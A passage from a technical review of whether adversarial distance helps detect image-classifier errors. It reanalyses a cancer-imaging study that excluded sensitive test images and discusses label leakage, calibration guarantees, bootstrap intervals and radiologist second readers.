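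The margin alone can also predict stability. Using a separate set of unlabelled images, Kalita and Singh chose a threshold that was higher than √2 times the largest logit movement for about 95% of them. By the flip inequality, an image whose margin exceeds this threshold can flip only if its logits move unusually far. They certified such images as stable, which covered 23% of the test images. In every evaluation, at most 0.3% of all images were certified but still flipped. The certified predictions were 98.9% accurate, compared with 82.6% for the rest.

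These results may not hold for adversarial distance. Mild edits, like the random noise discussed earlier, move the image in directions that don't depend on the model, and networks respond very differently to adversarial directions. Wrong predictions could therefore have steeper gradients than correct ones at the same margin, even if blur and rotation affect both equally.

The test at a fixed margin also gives little information about confident errors, because it included a group only if it had at least five correct and five wrong predictions. Each evaluation used 1,000 images, so the groups with the largest margins, which have the fewest errors, would often be excluded. This is one possible way to reconcile the negative result for mild edits with the advantage of adversarial distance for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

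### Inputs that mislead the confidence

Stability should help more when something has distorted the confidence. Kalita and Singh tested their 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption. Under the four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Stability under blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably a response to the noise.

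Under the other kinds of corruption, the consistency score was usually no better than the margin. Combining it with confidence helped most when the networks were most overconfident, but the gain depended on having labelled examples of the right kind of corruption. When Kalita and Singh used examples of the same noise to learn how to combine the scores, the AUROC rose by 0.13. It rose by 0.067 when they used other kinds of noise, and by 0.009 when they used only clean images.

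Deliberate attacks had a stronger effect. PGD perturbations of up to 2/255 made the networks very confident in wrong classes. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.32, far worse than chance, while the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.87. An attacker who knows about the score can design perturbations that keep the new prediction stable under the edits. With perturbations of up to 4/255, this attack made the score useless for telling attacked images from clean ones, but it changed only 6% of the predictions, compared with 98% for the ordinary attack.

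These exceptions concern altered inputs, so they don't show that stability helps to find errors on unaltered ones. The explanation based on blur also doesn't apply to adversarial distance, because searching for a perturbation that flips the prediction doesn't remove noise. Yan and Weng report that their method did better than confidence-based scores under 15 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, but they don't separate the distance score's contribution from that of radius-aware training.

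### Other scores that compete with confidence

Researchers have proposed many other ways to find errors, but confidence has been hard to beat. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), criticise the field for splitting into four groups, each with its own metrics and baselines. Shin and Kim, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), cite that paper's benchmark as evidence that no other score based on the logits consistently beats softmax confidence. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison, possibly the same benchmark, in which softmax confidence was the best score across many datasets and architectures.

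These comparisons probably don't include adversarial distance, since Yan and Weng say nobody had explored it for this purpose before. Confidence may also work less well on medical images. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues in which no single score was best in all settings when the medical images differed from the training data.

Some scores use the network's features, the numbers it passes to its last layer, instead of perturbing the image. Shin and Kim studied when such scores add anything to confidence. When they used the feature score alone, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class rather than the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with confidence, this gain fell to about 0.2 points. They argue that this kind of feature score mostly measures how clearly an image belongs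 to its predicted class, which confidence already reflects.

The remaining useful information lay outside the directions in which the features vary most. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the top 512 of these directions and measures how far the remainder is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with confidence. Across 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, the average AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for one network but only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for another. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence alone ranked errors poorly.

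The existing score closest to adversarial distance in their comparison is fDBD, which is based on decision boundaries in feature space. Its average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 below that of confidence on three ImageNet networks, but about 0.01 above it on two CIFAR-100 networks. These results are also for altered images. Shin and Kim suggest that boundary distance could catch the errors CANARY misses, where an image looks typical of the wrong class, but they didn't test this.

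A combined score can do worse than confidence alone. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image's features were from the centre of its predicted class. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.9230, and this distance alone had 0.8224. A logistic regression on confidence and entropy (another measure of uncertainty in the softmax probabilities) had 0.9235, and adding the distance lowered this to 0.8814.

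Extra information can't lower the best achievable AUROC, so the drop must come from how the scores were combined. The regression was fitted to 1,000 images, of which the classifier got only 76 wrong, and it optimised the fit of the predicted probabilities rather than the ranking that AUROC measures. A failed combination is therefore weak evidence that a score contains nothing new. The result also comes from a single training run.

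### Comparing images with the same confidence

The most direct test of whether distance adds information is to compare correct and wrong predictions with nearly the same confidence. Suppose the model classifies 1,000 nodules with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 and gets 80 wrong. We split the nodules at the median adversarial distance. If 60 of the errors are in the half with smaller distances and 20 are in the other half, the error rates are 12% and 4%, a difference that confidence doesn't show. If the errors split 41 to 39, distance adds almost no information.

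To test this over a whole test set, one can divide the predictions into bands of similar confidence, calculate the AUROC of distance within each band, and average the results, weighting each band by its number of pairs of correct and wrong predictions. An average of 0.5 means that distance does not help separate correct from wrong predictions of similar confidence, even if it ranks errors well over the whole test set.

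The bands have to be narrow. In a two-class model, confidences of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to margins of 2.2 and 4.6. If both fall in the same band, distance can appear to add information only because it increases with the margin. Researchers can check for this by calculating the margin's AUROC within each band, which should be close to 0.5. Defining the bands by margin is better than defining them by confidence, because the highest confidences are hard to tell apart. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. With more than two classes, the images in a band should have similar confidences as well as similar margins.

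Yan and Weng ran a looser version of this test for adversarial distance. They kept only predictions with confidence above a threshold and raised the threshold step by step. All the scores became worse at finding the remaining errors, but distance worsened the least. This suggests that distance contains some extra information about confident errors. But the predictions above a threshold still span a wide range of confidence, so the result doesn't establish how much distance adds at a fixed confidence.

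Another version of the test fits two models to predict whether the classifier is right. One uses only the existing scores, and the other also includes the new score. The test then compares their AUROCs on images that neither model was fitted to. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a design like this to test a score based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. Its baseline includes the margin and the disagreement between predictions for altered copies of the image. Replacing the saliency score with adversarial distance would test whether sensitivity adds anything to those baseline scores.

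Either version needs many errors. Suppose a band contains 950 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones. If distance is uninformative, its AUROC in that band has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result of 0.55 could easily be chance. The WideResNet makes only about 190 errors on all the CIFAR-10 test images not set aside for tuning. Even if combining all the bands lost no precision, the standard error would be about 0.02, as large as the difference in AUROC between distance and confidence for that network.

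## The cancer-imaging study that removed the most sensitive 20% of test images

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), Joel, Umrao and colleagues, based mainly at Yale School of Medicine, trained one network each for lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. They removed the 20% of test images whose predictions took the smallest adversarial perturbations to flip, then measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI.

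The exclusion was a small part of the study, which mostly concerns how much perturbations lower accuracy and how well adversarial training prevents this. The gain from exclusion appears in the abstract of the first version of the preprint, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021), but not in that of the journal version, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2022). The results below come from the June 2021 preprint, which had not been peer-reviewed.

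### The images and the networks

The CT dataset had 2,600 lung nodules from a public collection of 1,018 chest scans, the mammogram dataset had 1,696 breast lesions from 1,566 patients, and the MRI dataset had 4,000 brain images from 831 patients at the team's own institution. Each network classified its images as cancer or non-cancer, and the team balanced the two classes.

A clean error doesn't mean quite the same thing in the three datasets. Pathology reports confirmed the mammogram labels. According to the first version of the preprint, the team counted the CT nodules that had no pathology report as cancer if radiologists had rated them 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Some CT errors may therefore be disagreements with radiologists about ambiguous nodules. For MRI, Joel and colleagues first described 2,000 slices containing a tumour and 2,000 slices of normal brain, but in the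 June version they described 4,000 brain lesions. If the first description is right, the network only had to separate tumours from normal tissue, which is probably much easier than separating malignant growths from benign ones.

The team used two-thirds of each dataset for training and one-third for testing. The percentages in the June version fit test sets of 858 CT images, 560 mammograms and 1,320 MRI images, although it doesn't list these sizes. For example, 647 correct predictions out of 858 give the reported CT accuracy of 75.41%. The first version lists smaller test sets for CT (562) and mammograms (378), so the team evidently changed those splits later.

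All three networks used VGG16, a convolutional design from 2014. The team started from a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layers and trained it further on the medical images. The CT network had about 122 million parameters but only about 1,700 training images, which the team supplemented with flipped and rotated copies.

PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.002 reduced the networks' accuracy to 27% for CT, 28% for mammograms and 24% for MRI. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 only from 86% to 82%. Image size may explain part of this difference, because the CT and MRI inputs had 49 times as many pixel values as the CIFAR-10 inputs, and an L∞ perturbation can change all of them.

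### How the team chose the images to remove

Joel and colleagues hypothesised that the images whose predictions flip under the smallest perturbations are also the ones a network is most likely to misclassify when nobody has altered them. They defined a flip as a change from the network's own prediction on the clean image, not from the true label. (Under strong attacks, accuracy fell to about the clean error rate and not to zero, as it would if wrong predictions flipped too.)

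PGD took ten steps per image, each a quarter of the budget. The team removed an image if a budget below its dataset's threshold was enough to flip the prediction. They set each threshold to remove the most sensitive 20% of images.

| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD threshold | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.0006 |
| Accuracy, all test images | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% |
| Accuracy, kept images | 81.31% | 80.13% | 98.82% |
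| Gain in percentage points | 5.90 | 3.70 | 5.18 |

These thresholds are tiny. Joel and colleagues state in the journal abstract that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale is 0.0039. Even the MRI threshold is less than a sixth of that. Saving a perturbed image as an ordinary 8-bit file would usually erase such a change.

The preprint also describes scaling the pixels to unit variance. If the team scaled each image separately, the ranking would depend partly on the contrast of the original scan.

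### What the removed images contained

Joel and colleagues report accuracy for the whole test set and for the kept images, but not for the removed ones. We can calculate it by assuming they removed exactly 20%. Of every 1,000 CT images, the network misclassified 246. At 81.31% accuracy, the 800 kept images included about 150 of those errors. The other 96 must have been among the 200 removed images, which gives an error rate of 48%.

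| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, removed images | 48% | 38% | 27% |
| Error rate, kept images | 18.7% | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Share of all errors among the removed images | 39% | 33% | 85% |

On MRI, the removed fifth of the images contained more than four-fifths of the errors, and a removed image was about 23 times as likely to be misclassified as a kept one. This ratio was only 2.6 for CT and 1.9 for mammograms, and most of the errors on those scans stayed in the test set. The kept CT images still had an error rate of nearly one in five.

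The CT network classified only slightly more than half of its removed images correctly, hardly better than guessing between two classes. The mammogram network classified about 62% of its removed images correctly, and the MRI network about 73%. In all three datasets, exclusion therefore discarded more correct predictions than wrong ones.

The network misclassified almost a quarter of the CT images, so even a perfect ranking could not have placed all the errors in the removed fifth. If every removed image had been misclassified, accuracy would have risen by 18.9 points for CT and 19.1 for mammograms. For MRI, it could have risen by at most 6.4 points, to 100%. The actual gains were 31% of the maximum for CT, 19% for mammograms and 81% for MRI.

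Removing exactly 20% of the images fits the mammogram figures (112 of 560) and nearly fits the CT figures (173 of 858). It does not fit the MRI figures, because it would leave 1,056 images, and no whole number of errors among 1,056 gives an accuracy of 98.82%. The nearest shares that fit are about 16.5% and 23%. An exact 20% cut may have been impossible because many images shared the same measured distance. With either share, the removed images still include about 85% of the MRI errors, but their error rate could be anywhere from 24% to 33%.

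### Comparison with random removal

Accuracy on the kept images would change a little even if the team had removed images at random. If a test set has N images and accuracy p, and m images remain after random removal, the standard deviation of the accuracy on those images is

√[ p(1 − p)/m × (N − m)/(N − 1) ].

For CT, N is 858, m is 685 and p is 0.754, so the standard deviation is 0.74 percentage points. The 5.9-point gain is eight times that.

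| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation under random removal, in points | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gain divided by standard deviation | 8.0 | 4.1 | 15 |

The formula treats all images as independent, but several can come from the same patient. On average, there were 2.6 nodules per CT scan and 4.8 MRI images per patient. In the worst case, the classifier would get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, and the team would remove all of them or none. If every patient also had the same number of images, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of the square root of that number. The gains would then be about five standard deviations for CT, four for mammograms and seven for MRI. Unequal numbers of images per patient would lower these figures somewhat, but chance would still be a poor explanation for the gains.

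Joel and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20%, and they used the test images to set the thresholds. If they had tried several cut-offs and reported the best one, the gains would be somewhat inflated. But this could hardly account for all of the gains, because with a random ranking we would expect the best gain from ten cut-offs to be at most about 1.5 standard deviations above zero.

Adversarial distance therefore very probably carries information about errors in these three networks. This supports the claim that errors lie closer to the boundary on average, but any score reasonably linked to errors would also do better than removing images at random.

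### Comparison with two overlapping classes

The earlier example of two overlapping Gaussian classes provides a more demanding comparison. Its classifier is the best possible, its errors come only from the overlap, and distance from the boundary and confidence rank all cases in the same order. For each of the three networks, we can adjust the gap between the classes until the classifier is exactly as accurate as the network, then remove the 20% of cases nearest the boundary.

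| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on kept images, actual network | 81.3% | 80.1% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy on kept cases, Gaussian example | 80.4% | 81.6% | 98.5% |
| Share of errors removed, actual network | 39% | 33% | 85% |
| Share of errors removed, Gaussian example | 36% | 37% | 81% |

The example comes close to all three results, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. The MRI network's higher accuracy may therefore explain why its errors are much more concentrated, without adversarial distance working any better on MRI scans. When two classes overlap little, a classifier makes few errors, and nearly all of them lie close to the boundary.

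The match shows that ordinary ambiguity between two classes can produce gains of this size, even if distance adds no information to the networks' own confidence. It doesn't prove that the networks behave like the Gaussian classifier, since other patterns of errors could produce the same totals.

### What Joel and colleagues do not report

The preprint's most important omission is the accuracy after removing the 20% of images with the lowest confidence. Each network already produced a confidence for every test image, so this comparison would have required no further attacks. If removing the least confident CT images also eliminated about 83 errors, as removing the most sensitive ones did, measuring the distance would have had no benefit.

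The preprint gives no confidence intervals for the gains. If we treat the images as independent, a 95% interval for the error rate of the removed images is about 41% to 55% for CT and 29% to 47% for mammograms. Joel and colleagues also report only one network per dataset, so we don't know how much the gains would vary if they trained the networks again.

A single exclusion rate gives only one point on the risk–coverage curve besides full coverage. That isn't enough to calculate the AUROC or the AURC, so we can't compare these networks directly with those of Yan and Weng. Joel and colleagues also had CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks but report no exclusion results for them. Results for the CIFAR-10 network would have been especially informative because it made about 1,390 errors on 10,000 test images (86% accuracy), more than three times as many as the three medical networks together.

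Joel and colleagues also don't report the share of cancers detected or the share of non-cancers correctly cleared among the kept images. (Doctors call these sensitivity and specificity, but this sensitivity is unrelated to adversarial sensitivity.) Accuracy can rise while the detection of cancers gets worse. For example, suppose the CT test set contains 429 cancers, and the network misses 100 of them and raises 111 false alarms. The 173 removed images might consist of 85 detected cancers, 5 missed cancers, 78 false alarms and 5 correctly cleared nodules. Accuracy would then rise from 75.4% to 81.3%, as in the study, but the share of cancers detected would fall from 77% in the full set to 72% among the kept images.

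### The proposed use and later work

Joel and colleagues conclude that adversarial sensitivity is useful for identifying unaltered images at high risk of misclassification. They suggest giving such images to a trained radiologist instead of the model, which would help only if the radiologist reads them better than the model does. Their results support the conclusion in a limited sense, because the removed images had higher error rates in all three datasets. For CT and mammograms, however, the model would still make more than 60% of its original errors if a hospital followed this advice.

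The exclusion experiment appears to have no published replication. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives accuracies under attack that match the study's, but its discussion of adversarial vulnerability doesn't mention the gain from exclusion.

Two years later, several members of the team used the same three datasets in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023). They trained separate networks to detect perturbed images and removed the images these networks flagged, aiming to catch attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. They also calculated accuracy differently, counting each clean image that a detector wrongly removed as a wrong prediction. Every image removed in the 2021 experiment was clean, so the same calculation would give accuracies of about 65% for CT, 64% for mammograms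 and 79% for MRI, all lower than before the exclusion.

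## How the exclusion procedure can distort the result

Accuracy on the kept images can rise for reasons unrelated to how well adversarial distance ranks errors. Researchers may use the true label to compute the distance, tune the exclusion procedure on the same images they use to score it, or compare models on different sets of kept images.

### When the true label enters the distance

Adversarial distance does not use the true label. Many robustness evaluations instead use d_true, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction differ from the true label. For every clean error, d_true is zero. Scionis and colleagues use this definition, and Cinà and colleagues give every attack in AttackBench the true label. This convention suits their purpose of measuring how many predictions stay correct under attack, because an attacker does not need to alter an image that the model already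 gets wrong.

Removing the images with the smallest d_true, however, means removing errors first. If a model has accuracy a and we remove a share q of the images, the accuracy on the rest is

min(1, a / (1 − q)).

For example, a model that classifies 754 of 1,000 images correctly makes 246 errors, all with a distance of zero. Removing the 200 images with the smallest distances removes 200 errors and raises accuracy from 75.4% to 754/800 = 94.25%. This happens even if the true adversarial distance has no relation to errors. Removing every image below a positive threshold removes all 246 errors and raises accuracy to 100%.

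The true label can affect the distance by accident, because attack software often takes it as an input. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, the library doesn't attack an image that the model already misclassifies, and returns it with distance 0. Another library, Torchattacks, has the same problem in its version of the FAB attack, which attacks only correctly classified images and returns the others unchanged. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, describes the aim as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class of an input, which could mean either the predicted or the true class. One internal function in the Torchattacks code uses the model's predictions if it receives no labels, but the ordinary call always passes labels on. To measure adversarial distance, a user therefore has to supply the model's predictions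 in place of the true labels.

The same code also returns the image unchanged if the smallest perturbation it finds that flips the prediction is larger than the maximum budget, which is 8/255 by default. Someone who measures distance by subtracting the original image from the returned one would then record zero for the most stable images. Foolbox avoids this by recording an infinite distance when an attack fails.

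A label can also distort the distance in the opposite direction. Suppose a flip is correctly defined as a change from the model's prediction, but PGD computes its gradients from the true label. PGD raises the loss for the label it is given. If the model classifies a benign nodule as malignant, raising the loss for "benign" makes the prediction more firmly malignant, so the search moves away from the boundary and finds no flip. In a two-class task, errors would then have the largest distances, and the procedure would remove only correctly classified images.

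We can compare both kinds of leakage with the accuracies that Joel and colleagues reported for their cancer images.

| Accuracy on kept images | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all errors had distance zero | 94.3% | 95.5% | 100% |
| If all errors had the largest distances | 69.3% | 70.5% | 92.1% |
| Reported | 81.3% | 80.1% | 98.8% |

The first two rows assume that exactly 20% of the images are removed. Joel and colleagues instead removed images whose distance fell below a threshold. If every error had a distance of zero, this would have removed all the errors, and accuracy would have been 100% on all three datasets. Full leakage therefore doesn't explain their gains.

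Their attack results also suggest that the labels were not used. Strong attacks reduced accuracy to about the clean error rate rather than to zero. For MRI, accuracy under attack and the clean error rate were both 6.36%.

Anyone with access to the code can test for leakage by shuffling the test labels and recomputing the distances with the same random seed. The distances should be identical to the originals if there is no leakage. Distances of exactly zero and an AUROC of exactly 1 are also warning signs, and checking for them doesn't require rerunning anything.

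### Tuning the procedure on the test set

Even if measuring the distance requires no labels, researchers have to choose an attack, a norm, a way of scaling the pixels and a share of images to remove. If they try several versions on the test set and report the one with the highest accuracy, part of the gain is due to chance.

Suppose researchers try five attacks, two norms and three ways of scaling on the 858 CT images, and none of the 30 resulting rankings is related to the classifier's errors. If the rankings were independent, the best would be about two standard deviations above average. The standard deviation calculated earlier for random removal was 0.74 percentage points, so removing images by the best ranking would appear to raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. Real rankings would overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

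When the score is useful, removing more images tends to keep raising accuracy, so choosing the share of images to remove that gives the highest accuracy can leave very few. The choice of a single cut-off can also decide a comparison between models. When Scionis and colleagues changed the perturbation budget at which they compared adversarially robust networks, 17 of those trained on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

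Ranking the test images by distance and removing the lowest 20% uses no labels, so it doesn't inflate accuracy if the 20% is fixed in advance. But a hospital that receives one scan at a time can't rank it against scans that haven't arrived yet. It needs a fixed distance threshold, which has to be tested on separate images to see how many scans it removes and how many errors remain.

Researchers can avoid both problems by making every choice on a separate set of labelled images, called a calibration set, and then applying the finished procedure once to the test set. A calibration set can also provide a statistical guarantee.

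### A guaranteed error rate

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for choosing a score threshold so that the error rate on the kept images is below a target r*, except with a small probability δ. The user chooses r* and δ and supplies a trained classifier, a score meant to be higher for more reliable predictions, and m labelled calibration images.

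1. Sort the calibration images by score.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle image, and keep all the images at or above it.
3. Count the errors, k, among the n kept images. Find the error rate b that solves

   Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉.

4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to keep more images. Otherwise, raise it. Each new threshold is the score of the image in the middle of the remaining range.
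5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds (log₂ m rounded up), and report the last threshold with its b.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n images if the true error rate is b. The method chooses b to make this probability very small, so b is a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. If the true rate were higher, we would hardly ever see so few errors. The search tries several thresholds, and each could give a misleading result by chance, so the method divides δ equally among the rounds.

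Suppose we have 1,000 calibration nodules and want an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. There are ten rounds, each with a probability of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The first three might go as follows.

| Round | Nodules kept | Errors | Observed error rate | b | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 8.1% | Keep more |
| 2 | 750 | 60 | 8.0% | 10.9% | Keep fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 41 | 6.6% | 9.5% | Keep more |

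In the second round, the observed error rate is below the target, but the true rate could plausibly be above it, so the method rejects that threshold. The last round can also end with b above the target. The guarantee is for b, so the user has to check whether b meets the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate on the kept inputs is no higher than b. The guarantee holds for any score, including adversarial distance, but a poor score means that fewer inputs can be kept.

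They tested the method using softmax confidence as the score and δ = 0.001. For CIFAR-10, they set the thresholds on half of the 10,000 images held out from training and tested on the other half. Their network had an error rate of about 6.5% on all the held-out images. With a target error rate of 2%, the method kept 84.7% of the test images, and the network's error rate on those was 1.5%. With a target of 1%, the method kept 78.6%, and the error rate was 0.9%. They report 38 combinations of network, task and target across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the test error rate was below b in all of them.

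Their proof sketch has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but from the second round on, the threshold depends on how many errors the earlier rounds found in the same images. Gogulapati avoids this by fixing all the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. His experiment has five scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set, which makes 315 rules. He divides δ by 315 so that the bounds hold for all the rules at once, and he can then choose whichever rule keeps the most images.

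Dividing δ so many times makes the bounds cautious, which matters most with little data. Even if a rule makes no errors on the calibration images it keeps, it must keep at least 59 of them to guarantee an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 315 rules, it must keep 171. On CIFAR-10, where Gogulapati's classifier had an error rate of 7.1%, the table gives the share of test images that each score kept with a 5% target. (Feature distance is measured between the network's features, so it is not adversarial distance.)

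| Calibration images | Entropy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | No rule qualified |
| 500 | 80.6% | No rule qualified |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the test error rate for entropy was 2.05%, well below the 5% target, because the bounds are so cautious.

Joel and colleagues' test sets would support only a weak guarantee about the error rate on the images we keep. Suppose we calibrated on half of the CT images (429 nodules) and fixed a single threshold without using the labels. We would keep about 343 nodules, and at the error rate they found on kept images, the network would misclassify 64 of them, or 18.7%. We could guarantee only that the true error rate is below 22.5%, compared with the network's error rate of 24.6% on all the CT images.

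These guarantees also assume that the calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same population. Several nodules from one patient are not independent, and scans from another hospital may come from a different population. All of a patient's images should go in the same set, to keep calibration and test images separate. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the average error rate on the kept images, so the rate for a particular kind of patient can be higher.

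### Models that keep different images

Comparing models raises another problem, which calibration doesn't solve. Each model has its own adversarial distances, so the procedure excludes a different set of images for each one.

Suppose two models classify the same 100 images, and we exclude each model's 20 most sensitive images. Model A makes 10 errors, spread evenly over its range of distances. Model B makes 14 errors, mostly on sensitive images.

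| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all 100 images | 10 | 14 |
| Errors, 20 removed images | 2 | 10 |
| Errors, 80 kept images | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy, all images | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy, kept images | 90% | 95% |

Model A is the more accurate classifier, but model B looks better after exclusion. If the two models remove entirely different images, only 60 of the 80 images each model keeps are shared. The 95% and 90% were therefore measured on different sets of images, each determined by the model being tested.

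Model B's lower number of errors on the kept images is an advantage if someone else reads the removed ones. It shows that B's errors are easier to separate from its correct predictions, not that B classifies images more accurately.

Scoring both models on the images left after exclusion by B's distances favors B, because that exclusion removed most of B's errors. Keeping only the images that neither model's distances would exclude treats the two alike, but adding a third model changes the result. To find out which model is more accurate, one has to score them on all the images, or on a subset chosen without using any of the models.

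Using the same threshold for every model can also distort comparisons between models. Adversarial training can increase distances several times over, so a threshold that removes 20% of the images for an ordinary network may remove almost none for an adversarially trained one. The exclusion would then remove many of the ordinary network's errors from the test set but almost none of the adversarially trained network's.

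Robustness benchmarks have a related problem. Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area under the curve. They warn that areas from different models aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in accuracy on clean images. The area equals the average of d_true over all images, with every error counted as zero. Suppose two models both have an average distance of 0.10 for their correct predictions, but one is 95% accurate and the other 75%. Their areas are 0.095 and 0.075, a difference due entirely to accuracy.

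### Intervals for the gain

A gain in accuracy after exclusion needs a confidence interval. We can get one with the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new test set by resampling the existing one:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn.
2. Rank the images in this new set by distance, remove the most sensitive 20% and calculate the gain in accuracy.
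3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains form the interval.

Each round has to repeat the exclusion because the threshold depends on which images are in the test set. If the threshold came from a separate calibration set, it stays fixed, and the interval describes the performance of that particular threshold. Neither case requires running the attacks again, because an image's distance depends only on the image and the network.

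Resampling whole patients matters when the errors are concentrated in a few patients. The MRI network made only about a dozen errors on the images it kept. If these came from twelve patients, almost every resample would include some of them. If they all came from three patients, about one resample in 20 would include none of the three, and the accuracy on the kept images could then reach 100%. Resampling single images would hide this uncertainty.

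Without the image-level data, we can only approximate the intervals for Joel and colleagues' gains. In the table, we treat the cut-off as fixed and make the same two assumptions about patients as in the earlier comparison with random removal.

| | Gain in points | 95% interval, independent images | 95% interval, identical outcomes within patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 | 3.3 to 8.5 |
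| Mammogram | 3.7 | 1.8 to 5.7 | 1.7 to 5.7 |
| MRI | 5.2 | 4.1 to 6.3 | 2.8 to 7.5 |

All the intervals are above zero, but they are too wide to show that exclusion worked better on one type of scan than on another.

We can use the same resamples to compare two scores. In each resample, we remove 20% of the images by distance and, separately, 20% by confidence, and record the difference between the two accuracies. Much of the random variation cancels out because both scores are applied to the same images. Gogulapati compared AUROCs in this way, with 2,000 resamples of the CIFAR-10 test set. Adding feature distance to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop. He resampled single images, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but would be wrong for a dataset with several nodules from one patient.

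The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on the test images, but not how much it depends on the training run. To measure that, researchers have to train the network several times and repeat the whole procedure for each version.

### Removing images for other reasons

Researchers can remove test images without distorting the result if they fix the rule for removal without using the model. They often find duplicate images, scans too blurred for anyone to read, or labels that contradict the pathology report, and they can remove or correct these by such a rule. Every model is then tested on the same images, and the accuracy has a clear meaning, such as accuracy on readable scans with confirmed diagnoses.

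Correcting labels can still introduce a bias if the model's predictions determine which labels people check. Suppose a two-class model is truly right on 900 of 1,000 images, and 20 labels, spread at random, are wrong. About 18 of these belong to images that the model classifies correctly, so they look like errors. The other two belong to images it misclassifies, so they look like correct predictions. The measured accuracy is 88.4%. If reviewers check only the apparent errors, they correct the 18 labels but miss the other two, and measured accuracy rises to 90.2%. If they check every label, they get the true figure of 90%.

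Dong and colleagues' results suggest that sensitive images are often ambiguous or mislabelled, so a team could legitimately use adversarial distance to send the most sensitive ones to experts first. The experts should judge each image without seeing the model's prediction, and any image whose label they confirm should stay in the test set, even if the model gets it wrong.

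## What accuracy after exclusion means in use, and how to report it

Removing sensitive images from a test set doesn't change the model. Joel and colleagues' CT network classified 75.4% of all test images correctly and 81.3% of those left after exclusion. The 81.3% figure describes a system that gives no answer for a fifth of the nodules. It means little unless it is reported with the coverage and what happens to the patients whose images were excluded.

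### Adding a second reader

Suppose a radiologist reads every image that the model declines. The accuracy of the whole system is then

system accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the coverage, a is the model's accuracy on the kept images and h is the radiologist's accuracy on the others. For CT, the kept images contribute 0.8 × 81.3% = 65.0%. The model alone reaches 75.4%, so the radiologist has to add more than 10.4 percentage points from a fifth of the images, which takes an accuracy above 52%. That is the model's own accuracy on the removed images.

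| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Reader accuracy needed to match it | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| System, if the reader is right on 75% | 80.0% | 79.1% | 94.1% |
| System, if the reader is right on 90% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 97.1% |
| Model, kept images only | 81.3% | 80.1% | 98.8% |

The system reaches the accuracy in the last row only if the reader is as accurate on the removed images as the model is on the kept ones. For MRI, the reader would have to be right on 98.8% of the images that are hardest for the model.

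A radiologist who read every CT image and was right on 90% of all nodules would be more accurate than the combined system, which is right on 83%. In that case, using the model saves time but lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

### When people find the same images hard

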